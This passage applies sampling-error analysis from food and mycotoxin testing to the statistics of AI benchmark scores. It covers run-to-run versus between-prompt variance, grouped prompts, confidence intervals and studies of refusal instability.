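Food laboratories have a similar problem with mycotoxins, the poisons that moulds produce in crops. Ozer, Oktay Basegmez and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling dried figs for aflatoxin*, took sixteen 10 kg samples from each of 20 commercial lots of figs suspected of containing aflatoxin, a common mycotoxin. They ground each sample with water, took two 55 g portions from it, and analysed two small volumes of liquid from each portion. In a lot with 10 micrograms of aflatoxin per kilogram, the variance was 47.20 for sampling, 0.29 for preparation and 0.13 for analysis. A single test of such a lot has a relative standard deviation of 69%, which would barely change if the analysis had no error.

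Studies of other foods used the same kind of design. *Standardisation of mycotoxin sampling procedures* (Whitaker, 2003) gives the shares for shelled peanuts, *Sampling hazelnuts for aflatoxin* (2006) gives them for hazelnuts, and *Sampling Almonds for Aflatoxin, Part I* (Whitaker, Slate and colleagues, 2006) gives them for almonds.

| Food | Sample | Sampling | Preparation | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
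| Shelled peanuts | 5 kg | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Almonds | 10 kg | 96.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Dried figs | 10 kg | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Hazelnuts | 10 kg | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Analytical error makes up a larger share of the total error for the peanuts, partly because the laboratory tested them by thin-layer chromatography, an older and less precise method than the liquid chromatography used for the almonds and hazelnuts.

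Sampling is the largest source of error because most nuts contain no aflatoxin and a few contain a great deal. *Sampling and sample preparation methods for determining concentrations of mycotoxins in foods*, from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), describes 84 samples of 100 g from a 10-tonne batch of raw peanuts. Only 13 contained any aflatoxin, and the highest concentration was about 20 times the average for the batch. After crushing, all 204 samples contained aflatoxin, and the highest concentration was only 2.5 times the average. Crushing spread the aflatoxin from each contaminated nut across many samples, much as crushing ore breaks up patches of gold.

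### Wheat

Deoxynivalenol, which the mould *Fusarium* produces in grain, is the best-known exception. For *Sampling, sample preparation, and analytical variability associated with testing wheat for deoxynivalenol* (2000), Whitaker, Hagler and colleagues tested wheat from 24 commercial lots. At a concentration of 5 milligrams per kilogram, the relative standard deviations were 6.3% for sampling, 10.0% for preparation and 6.3% for analysis. Variance is proportional to the squares of these figures, so preparation contributed 56% of it, and sampling and analysis contributed 22% each. Some copies of the abstract give 5.3% for analysis, but only 6.3% agrees with the reported total of 13.4%.

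Kernel size explains part of the difference. According to IARC, a gram of wheat holds about 30 kernels, while a gram of peanuts holds about one. Each 0.454 kg sample in this experiment therefore held over 13,000 kernels, whereas the same weight of peanuts would hold about 450.

The design also left out some of the sampling error. Whitaker, Hagler and colleagues took one 20 kg bulk sample from each lot and split it into 32 test samples. This measures the error from dividing a bag of wheat, but not the differences between parts of a truckload. IARC describes an experiment on barley that tried both approaches. When the researchers split large bulk samples, preparation and analysis contributed more variance than sampling did, even for test samples of only 0.1 kg. When they took ten separate 2.5 kg samples from each of ten truckloads, sampling, preparation and analysis contributed about equally.

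Later studies of wheat mostly found that sampling was the largest source of error. Gaba, Slate and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the sampling, sample preparation, and analytical variability associated with testing wheat*, tested 15 lots with 1 kg samples. At 2 milligrams per kilogram, the total relative standard deviation was 10.7%. Sampling contributed 67% of the variance, preparation 18% and analysis 15%. Hallier, Celette and David (2011), in *Effects of sampling and extraction on deoxynivalenol quantification*, also identified grain sampling as the critical step.

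Much of the reversal comes from better laboratory work. Converted back to relative standard deviations, the 2019 shares are 8.8% for sampling, 4.5% for preparation and 4.1% for analysis. The preparation error is less than half the 10.0% from 2000. Gaba and colleagues extracted 100 g of ground grain instead of 25 g, and four times the mass should halve the error. The sampling error is larger than in 2000 even though the samples were twice as heavy. The lower toxin concentration may account for some of this, because relative errors grow as concentration falls.

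Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Approach to Reducing Errors in Deoxynivalenol Quantification*, sampled a 30-tonne truckload of wheat at 200 points and used the results to simulate different testing procedures. For an international standard that requires ten 100 g samples from a truck, they estimated a sampling error of 19.9% and a total error of 20.3%, so sampling accounted for 96% of the variance. They recommend 11 samples of 500 g instead, which lowers the sampling error to 8.6%, the total error to 12.9% and sampling's share of the variance to 44%. Under this procedure the laboratory steps together contribute more than sampling, partly because Li and colleagues analyse only 5 g of ground wheat, while the standard requires 25 g. They still call sampling the largest source of error, which may be true if each step is considered separately.

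In the wheat studies, sampling contributed from 22% to 96% of the variance, depending on whether the samples came from one bag or from all over a truck, how heavy they were and how much ground grain the laboratory analysed. The studies therefore do not establish a fixed ranking of the errors for wheat.

### When sampling error dominates

If s is the sampling variance for a 1 kg sample and M is the mass of the sample in kilograms, the variance share of sampling is approximately

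(s/M) / (s/M + P + A)

Sampling dominates when s is large, M is small, and the preparation variance P and analytical variance A are small.

A large s usually means that the substance sits in few particles. For example, Whitaker and Johansson (2005) applied the same aflatoxin testing procedure to maize at two concentrations. At 10 nanograms per gram, where only a small percentage of kernels contain the toxin, sampling contributed 83% of the variance and the total relative standard deviation was 122%. At 10,000 nanograms per gram, where many more kernels contain it, sampling contributed 41% of the variance and preparation 57%, and the total relative standard deviation was 5.1%. Analysis contributed no more than 2% of the variance in either case, so it can remain a minor source of error even when sampling is no longer the largest.

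The effect of sample mass is clearest in cottonseed. For a lot with 100 micrograms of aflatoxin per kilogram, IARC gives a standard deviation between tests of 87 for 1 kg samples, 32 for 8 kg and 19 for 32 kg. If sampling were the only source of error, the figure for 32 kg would be about 15. The results fit a sampling variance of about 7,440/M, where M is the sample mass in kilograms, plus a constant variance of about 130 from the later stages. By this fit, sampling contributes 98% of the variance for a 1 kg sample, 64% for a 32 kg sample and less than half above about 58 kg.

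Whether an instrument counts as precise depends on the size of the other errors. In the wheat study from 2000, an analytical error of 6.3% contributed 22% of the variance. The same error would have contributed less than 1% in the figs, where the sampling error was more than ten times as large. In gold ore, sampling error is usually larger than analytical error because the gold is scarce and uneven, a few kilograms of core represent many tonnes of rock, and a fire assay is accurate to within a few per cent.

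### Errors that duplicates share

Duplicates measure only errors that differ between the two samples in a pair, because a shared bias, however large, cancels out when their results are compared. During audits of commercial laboratories, Smee found cloth sample bags that had leaked drill cuttings onto the floor. If the finest material leaks out and contains more gold than the rest, both samples will give low results that agree well. Smee and Stanley also criticise laboratories that scoop powder from the top of a bowl they cannot move, because the top may differ from the rest. A second scoop from the top would probably have the same bias.

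Duplicate samples also don't measure the error from choosing where to drill, because both halves of the core come from the same hole. The shares of 72% and 96.7% for field sampling therefore leave out the variation between holes, and sampling accounts for a larger share of the error in an estimate for a whole deposit.

Laboratories can check their own bias with reference materials of known content, but these cannot detect bias introduced before a sample reaches the laboratory. Tittlemier, Crellin and colleagues point out in *Design of a quality control scheme to assess sample preparation performance* that laboratories often test their performance on grain that arrives already ground, so the tests cannot reveal errors in their own handling and grinding. For bias in the field, a Royal Society of Chemistry brief suggests comparing the routine method with a more elaborate one that specialists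 believe to be unbiased, but adds that this is often impracticable. Most estimates of sampling error leave this bias out.

Another approach is to have several people sample the same material, each by the method they think suitable. In the first practical trial, samplers measured the moisture in a 20-tonne batch of butter. The Analytical Methods Committee reports that the resulting uncertainty was 2.2 times as large as the estimate from one sampler's duplicates, which means the duplicates had accounted for only about a fifth of the variance.

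## Theory: how a failure rate varies with the prompts chosen

A model can fail occasionally on every prompt or every time on a few, much as an ore can hold its gold as fine dust or as coarse grains. In ore, coarse grains increase the sampling error. When an evaluator measures a failure rate with one run per prompt, the way failures are spread across prompts does not affect the error, but it does determine how much the evaluator would gain by running the prompts again.

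### The variance of a benchmark score

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on prompt i, meaning the proportion of failures over indefinitely many runs of that prompt. The average of pᵢ over the input population is p, the failure rate the evaluator wants to know. Each answer counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

The results then vary for two reasons. Some prompts are more likely to cause a failure than others, which gives the between-prompt variance:

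V_b = average of (pᵢ − p)²

The same prompt can also fail in one run and pass in the next. For prompt i, the variance of a single run is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average over all prompts is the run-to-run variance:

V_r = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the evaluator draws N prompts independently, runs each one R times and averages all the results. Repeating a prompt divides its run-to-run variance by R. It does nothing to the between-prompt variance, because all R runs share the same pᵢ. One prompt's average therefore has a variance of V_b + V_r/R, and averaging over N prompts divides this by N:

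Var(score) = (V_b + V_r/R) / N

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula from the law of total variance, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of programming ability. The formula has the same form as Visman's A/W + B/N for ore. If each of N portions weighs w, the total weight W is Nw, and Visman's expression becomes (B + A/w)/N. Prompts correspond to portions, and runs per prompt correspond to the weight of each portion.

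### The limit on gains from repeated runs

More runs shrink only the V_r term. The most that repetition can achieve is to remove that term altogether, which divides the variance by

(V_b + V_r) / V_b = 1 + V_r/V_b

Miller works through a case in which the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. V_b is then 1/12 and V_r is 1/6, so the limit is 3. Two runs per prompt remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

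New prompts have no such limit. If the evaluator can afford T answers in total, N equals T/R and the variance is (R × V_b + V_r)/T, which is smallest when R is 1. This assumes that prompts are free, but someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is

R = √(V_r/V_b × c_p/c_g)

With equal variances and prompts that cost 25 times as much as a run, for example, the evaluator should run each prompt five times.

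### Two models with the same failure rate

Model A fails 10% of the time on every prompt. Model B always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an overall failure rate of 10%.

For model A, every pᵢ is 0.1, so V_b is 0 and V_r is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For model B, a tenth of the prompts have a pᵢ of 1 and the others have a pᵢ of 0. V_b is therefore 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, while V_r is 0 because every run of a prompt gives the same result.

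With 500 prompts and one run each, the standard error is √(0.09/500), or 1.34 percentage points, for both models. With 20 runs each, model A's standard error falls to √(0.09/(20 × 500)), or 0.30 points. Model B's stays at 1.34 points because the other 19 runs of each prompt give the same result as the first. Most real models probably lie between these extremes, as would a model C that fails half the time on 20% of prompts.

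| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-prompt variance, V_b | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Run-to-run variance, V_r | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Standard error, 1 run per prompt | 1.34 points | 1.34 points | 1.34 points |
| Standard error, 20 runs per prompt | 0.30 points | 1.34 points | 0.92 points |
| Standard error, unlimited runs | 0 | 1.34 points | 0.89 points |

These models would be indistinguishable after a single run, because each would fail about 50 times. A second run would separate A from B, because about five of model A's 50 failures would recur, compared with all 50 of model B's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for this property, whether a system consistently succeeds or consistently fails at the same task.

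Two runs per prompt are also enough to estimate V_r, with the formula that geologists use for duplicate samples: average half the squared difference between the two results. Half the squared difference is 1/2 if the results differ and 0 if they agree. Model A's runs differ on 18% of prompts, so the average is 0.09, the correct value of V_r. Subtracting V_r/2 from the variance of the two-run averages gives V_b. For their own benchmark, Zhou and colleagues considered such estimates a better reason to repeat runs than the gain in precision.

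Evaluators sometimes try to remove run-to-run variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. If model A's most likely answer is always safe, it never fails at a temperature of zero, although users at the normal setting would still see failures 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature can also turn run-to-run variance into between-prompt variance. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, V_b triples from 1/12 to 1/4. When the model answers with a single word or letter, a safer option is to read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which eliminates V_r without changing the behaviour.

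### Why unevenness matters less than in ore

The two variances always add up to the same total for a given failure rate:

V_b + V_r = (average of pᵢ² − p²) + (p − average of pᵢ²) = p(1 − p)

With one run per independently drawn prompt, the variance of the score is therefore p(1 − p)/N, however unevenly the failures are distributed across prompts. This is because any increase in the variation between prompts reduces the variation between runs of the same prompt by the same amount.

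A prompt can contribute at most one failure per run, but ore has no such constraint because gold grains differ in mass. A benchmark therefore behaves like an ore whose gold grains all have the same mass, and its precision depends mainly on the number of failures. If failures are rare and the evaluator expects λ of them, the relative standard error is about 1/√λ, as it was for gold grains. At AILuminate's limit for the top grade, λ is 12 and the relative standard error is 29%.

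### Failures that differ in severity

The constraint disappears once some failures count for more than others. Suppose that the evaluator gives each failure a severity s and averages this over all prompts, with 0 for a safe answer. If failures are rare, the relative variance of the result is approximately

(average of s²) / (λ × (average of s)²)

where the averages are over failures. This is the formula for gold grains of unequal mass, with severity in place of mass.

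In a test with 500 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, the relative standard error of the average harm is 13% if all failures are equally severe. If one failure in 50 is 100 times as severe as the others, the error rises to 67%. The test then contains one severe failure on average, and 37% of such tests contain none. The average harm measured in those tests would be about a third of its true value.

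Models that make errors equally often can differ in how severe those errors are. Jason Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored factual errors by 21 models on a scale up to 4, where the highest scores indicate confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of questions wrongly. In the curves fitted to their more serious errors, however, the number of errors fell by a factor of about 4.5 per point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. The exact slopes are uncertain, because the ranking of models changed a great deal when Wang used a coarser scale. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates unsafe answers on four levels, from negligible to high, based on both the severity and the likelihood of the possible harm.

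### Prompts that come in groups

Benchmark designers often write several versions of one request or fill in the same template with different details. If a model fails on one version, it will probably fail on others, so the prompts are not independent draws.

Let each group contain m prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two prompts in the same group. Every prompt then shares part of its error with m − 1 others, and the variance becomes

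Var(score) = (V_b + V_r/R)/N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate.

Unevenness now increases the error of a simple failure rate too. Suppose the 500 prompts consist of 50 templates with ten versions each. Model A fails at the same rate on every prompt, so ρ is 0 and its standard error remains 1.34 points. If model B fails on either all ten versions of each template or none, ρ is 1 and its standard error rises to 4.24 points, the same as with 50 independent prompts. A scoop of ore that picks up neighbouring fragments from a rich layer has a similar effect.

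Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points, about 3.5 times as large, for 100 problems from ten templates. With the measured ρ of 0.74, the formula predicts a factor of only 2.8 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Drawing 100 templates used up a large part of those available, so scores from those draws varied less than the formula predicts. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted a factor of 3.49 for problems outside the pilot data and measured 3.52.

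Groups in real benchmarks differ in size, so Miller recommends adding up the shared errors directly. If xᵢ is the score on prompt i, x̄ is the average and SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, the corrected standard error is the square root of

SE₀² + (1/N²) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error. On another reading test, RACE-H, it added only 10%.

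The same problem affects safety tests. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 answers to 350 prompts, which the researchers reused across models and settings. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set carried about as much information as 1,716 independent answers, and the published error margins were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each rule underlies about 45 questions. The correlation among them is about 0.9, so together they carry hardly more information than one question.

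Grouping does not always change the conclusion. The 10,709 culture-specific prompts in *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, come from 1,452 descriptions of harm. When the researchers averaged the results within groups, their main estimate fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 and remained far larger than chance could explain.

### A fixed list or a population of prompts

All of these formulas treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population. Someone who cares only about the prompts on the list has no prompt-sampling error at all. The variance is then

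Var(score on the fixed list) = V_r / (N × R)

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two quantities separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The researchers tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

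NIST's summary of the report shows how much the choice matters on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √N, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without good evidence that they would differ on similar ones. Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

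Their analysis includes a mild real-world version of the contrast between models A and B. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question and less from run to run than results on the logic questions. When yes-or-no scores have the same average, V_b and V_r have a fixed sum, so if one is larger the other must be smaller.

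A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if each were a separate prompt. With 20 runs of 500 prompts, this gives a standard error of √(0.09/10,000), or 0.30 points, for model B. The correct figure is 1.34 points for the population and zero for the fixed list, so the pooled figure is too low for the first and too high for the second. Zhou and colleagues found smaller errors in both directions in their own data.

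Wang considers the fixed-list reading appropriate only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions. The same applies to a developer who wants to confirm that a model now refuses 200 known attacks. But a claim that a chatbot rarely helps with violent crime is about a population of messages, including ones nobody has written yet. The choice hardly arises for ore, because a mining company does not care about the grade of one 50 g charge for its own sake.

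The population can also include languages outside the benchmark. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) treats the languages in a benchmark as a sample of possible languages, and reports much more variation between languages than between repeated tests in one language. An error margin calculated from tests in English alone does not include that variation.

### Error margins on small benchmarks

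Evaluators usually report a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

If a model fails on 1 prompt out of 30, the usual interval for its failure rate runs from −3% to 10%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If it fails on none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the evaluator knew the rate exactly.

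Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely both performed well. For 1 failure in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 17%.

An average over all possible failure rates understates the problem for safety tests, where failures are usually rare. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 100 prompts, 37% of tests will have no failures and give an interval of zero width. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The result is the same for a rate of 0.1% and 1,000 prompts, because the expected number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. A few hundred prompts are therefore not always enough.

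Small tests are even harder when prompts are grouped, because the evaluator has only a few groups from which to estimate how much groups differ. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's correction also produced intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian method that allowed for the groups was accurate at every size, though the simulated data came from the statistical model this method assumes. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on other prompts instead. For GSM-Symbolic, this raised the proportion of accurate intervals to between 93% and 98%.

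### Three predictions

For the same total number of answers, new independent prompts should help more than repeated runs of old ones, and they can never do worse. How much better they do depends on V_r/V_b and needs to be measured. If real models resemble model B, the limit on gains from repetition will be close to 1. If they resemble model A, repeated runs will do almost as well as new prompts. Comparisons between two models are a partial exception. When both models answer the same prompts and have higher failure rates on the same ones, much of the between-prompt variance cancels out of the difference between them. Wang found that most of the remaining variance was usually run-to-run, which makes extra runs more useful.

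**More prompts should help more than a better judge**, as with gold, where a better instrument barely improves the estimate. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are few and fall in both directions, because more prompts cannot correct a bias. But *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that on three of four benchmarks scored by a language model, two judges with 30 prompts distinguished between systems more reliably than one judge could with any number of prompts. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, recommend finding the largest source of error before choosing a design, since more judges reduce only the variance due to judges and more prompts only the variance due to prompts.

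**Small tests should miss concentrated failures.** Two models can both fail 0.1% of the time, even if the first has a 0.1% chance of failing on every prompt and the second always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. A test with 500 prompts and one run each has a 61% chance of finding no failures in either model. With 20 runs per prompt, that chance falls below 0.01% for the first model. It stays at 61% for the second, because rerunning the same prompts can't reveal failures on prompts outside the test.

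## Repeated runs: variation between prompts and between answers

Researchers have measured the run-to-run variance, V_r, and the between-prompt variance, V_b, on several tests. These measurements show how much better it is to add new prompts than to repeat runs. Most of the tests have right answers that a program can check, so the judge adds little error.

### Programming problems

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and later dropped one because some answers to it were missing. Each of 16 models answered each of the other 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt template and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's checker accepted or rejected each of the 15,840 programs.

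The average model had the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Most models were therefore closer to model B of the previous section, which always fails on some prompts and never on others, than to model A, which fails equally often on all prompts.

| Model | Pass rate | V_b | V_r | Limit on variance reduction | Most the interval can narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
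| Qwen-Turbo | 35% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 1.05 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 1.29 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 0.088 | 0.048 | 1.54 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 1.71 | 23% |

Unlimited runs would divide the variance by 1 + V_r/V_b. The median of this limit was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's 95% interval by only 14%. Adding 34 new problems and running each problem once would narrow it as much. The limit was higher for the models that passed more than 80% of the problems, so repetition may help strong models more than the median suggests.

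If an evaluator pools five runs on each of the 99 problems in the same data as 495 independent results, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 is 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for a claim about new problems and 4.1 points for a claim about these 99 alone. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for these 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true score only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

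Zhou and colleagues caution that these results apply to one benchmark at one temperature. V_r shrinks towards zero as the temperature falls, and a temperature of 0.3 is lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in programming tests with many attempts per problem. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher limit.

### The best number of runs

The previous section's formula for the best number of runs follows from a fixed budget. If a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, a budget C pays for N = C/(c_p + R × c_g) problems with R runs each. Substituting this N into the formula for the variance of a score gives

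Var(score) = (V_b c_p + V_r c_g + V_b c_g R + V_r c_p/R) / C

The first two terms do not depend on R. The third grows with R, because the evaluator spends money on reruns that could have paid for new problems. The fourth shrinks, because the run-to-run variance averages out. The sum is smallest when the third and fourth terms are equal, which gives

R = √(V_r/V_b × c_p/c_g)

For a typical model in this experiment, V_r/V_b is about 0.28, so R is 0.53 × √(c_p/c_g). A second run starts to look worthwhile once a problem costs more than about four times as much as a run. Five runs are best if a problem costs about 88 times as much, and 17 are best if it costs 1,000 times as much. Even then, 17 runs per problem give a standard error only 10% smaller than one run per problem would on the same budget.

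The exact choice of R hardly matters either. If a problem costs ten times as much as the evaluator assumed when choosing five runs, the interval is 1.3% wider than it would be with the best R, and if a problem costs a tenth as much, the interval is 9% wider.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to estimate V_r/V_b in a pilot. Zhou and colleagues tested such pilots by estimating the limit from two or three runs on half the problems and comparing the estimate with the limit for the other half. The estimates were off by about 0.2 to 0.3 on average, which is a large error when the median limit is only 0.34 above 1, but they are accurate enough to show whether a model resembles A or B.

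### Comparing two models on the same questions

Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance usually exceeds the variance between questions. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but it concerns the gap between two models on the same questions, where shared difficulty cancels out.

Random variation between answers does not cancel, because each model generates its answers independently. For models A and B with N questions and one run each, the variance of the difference is

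[V_b(A) + V_b(B) − 2r √(V_b(A) × V_b(B)) + V_r(A) + V_r(B)] / N

where r is the correlation between the two models' chances of passing each question.

In the programming results, the two values of V_b for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini add up to 0.391, and the two values of V_r add up to 0.096. If the two models' results were uncorrelated across problems (r = 0), run-to-run variance would make up 20% of the variance of the difference. With a correlation of 0.9, it would make up 71%. It exceeds half once r is above about 0.76. The same data can therefore support both conclusions, depending on whether the evaluator wants one model's score or the gap between two.

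In Wang's data, models with similar overall scores tended to succeed on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores due to the choice of questions was typically less than half that due to repeated answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point.

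Pairing and repetition work best together. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. If two models each pass about half of them, and the evaluator runs each question once without pairing the results, the smallest statistically significant difference between the models is 11 percentage points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers it to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

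Temperature also explains part of the disagreement. On CRUXEval, which tests how well models work out what short programs do, the variance between questions was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and the run-to-run variance was larger at 0.8, while the total was about the same at both. Wang found run-to-run variance generally larger at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, well above the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used.

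A developer checking whether a new model is safer than the last one on the same prompts therefore has good reason to run each prompt several times. A developer estimating the new model's failure rate should usually add prompts first. But Wang measured only whether answers were correct. Companies train their models to refuse different things, so refusals by models from different developers may be less closely correlated than their mathematical errors, and less of the variance between prompts would cancel when those models are compared.

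### The sources of error in an MMLU score

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing also varied the wording of the instructions. Messing gave three models 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, using four wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
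|---|---|
| Questions | 79.9% |
| Differences in which questions each model finds hard | 10.5% |
| Choice of models | 6.7% |
| Wording | 2.7% |

Repeated answers therefore account for almost none of the variance. The design exaggerates the contrast, because scores are averaged over eight repeats, three temperatures and four wordings of every question, which reduces the run-to-run variance but not the variance between questions. The shares would be different for a test with one run per question.

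Messing simulated two plans for collecting answers. One asked each question three times. The other used a small pilot to decide what to add next, which led it to add new questions until it had used all 200 and only then try new wordings. For the same number of answers, the plan with three repeats had an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

### Refusals that change from run to run

A model's refusals of dangerous requests may be less stable than its solutions to mathematics problems, because a request, unlike a sum, can be borderline. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this on four small models with 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in an answer) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial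 help or full compliance.

Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. The average share with more than one label fell from 25% to 11% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 18% when Larsen counted it as compliance.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. A single run's agreement with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature fell from 98.7% at a temperature of 0 to 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These four figures are somewhat too high, because the single run is one of the five that determine the majority.

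Answers to requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but this happened for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models had learned a clear rule for self-harm but not for copyright. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore show more run-to-run variance than one made up of blatant ones.

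Larsen concludes that testing each request once can seriously misrepresent a model's safety. This is true of individual requests, but much less so of the overall refusal rate, because many of the wrong labels cancel out. The published averages give a rough upper limit on the effect of run-to-run variation on that rate. At a temperature of 1.0, the five runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave more than one label for 23.6% of requests, and on average 7.4% of the labels differed from the most common one for that request. Two runs of the same request therefore differed at most about 13% of the time. V_r is half that, or at most 0.067. With 876 requests and one run each, run-to-run variation adds a standard error of at most 0.9 points to the refusal rate.

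We can use the same figures to estimate how much repetition could help. The model refused 79% of the time across all temperatures. If the rate was similar at a temperature of 1.0, the total variance of one answer was 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, and run-to-run variance made up at most 41% of it. Unlimited runs would then narrow the interval by no more than about 23%, the same as for the most variable model in the programming experiment. At a temperature of 0, run-to-run variance made up at most 8% of the total. For this small model, the choice of requests contributed more to the error in the refusal rate than the variation between answers did.

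A model is not fully repeatable even at a temperature of 0. Qwen 2.5 7B, another of the models, gave identical answers in all five runs for only 18% of requests, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also caused some of the label changes. For 9 of the 154 requests with five identical answers, it gave the answers different labels.

New prompts cannot entirely replace repeated runs, because users can send the same request again. If a model complies with a harmful request in 5% of runs, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen found at least one full compliance for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. For half of these 454, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average. Evaluators concerned about persistent users have to estimate each prompt's failure probability, which is impossible with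 a single run.

### Rewording a prompt

Evaluators can also repeat a test with different wording. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, using 150 tasks in which a model has to call a software tool with the right settings. They ran three models ten times at a temperature of 0, then tried four small changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools, with five runs each.

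Average scores barely changed across the four wordings: Llama 3.1 8B passed 71% to 73% of the tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash 80% to 82%, and Llama 3.3 70B 82% each time. But the models did not always pass the same tasks from one wording to the next, and Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning.

Those ratios are misleading because they compare the standard deviation of the change on single tasks, for rewording, with the standard deviation of the change in the average over 150 tasks, for reruns. Averaging alone makes the rerun figure about 12 times smaller (√150). The appendix also gives the rerun figures for single tasks, which allow a fair comparison. When each task either passes or fails, the square of the single-task standard deviation is approximately the share of results that changed.

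| Model | Results that changed on a rerun | Results that changed between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

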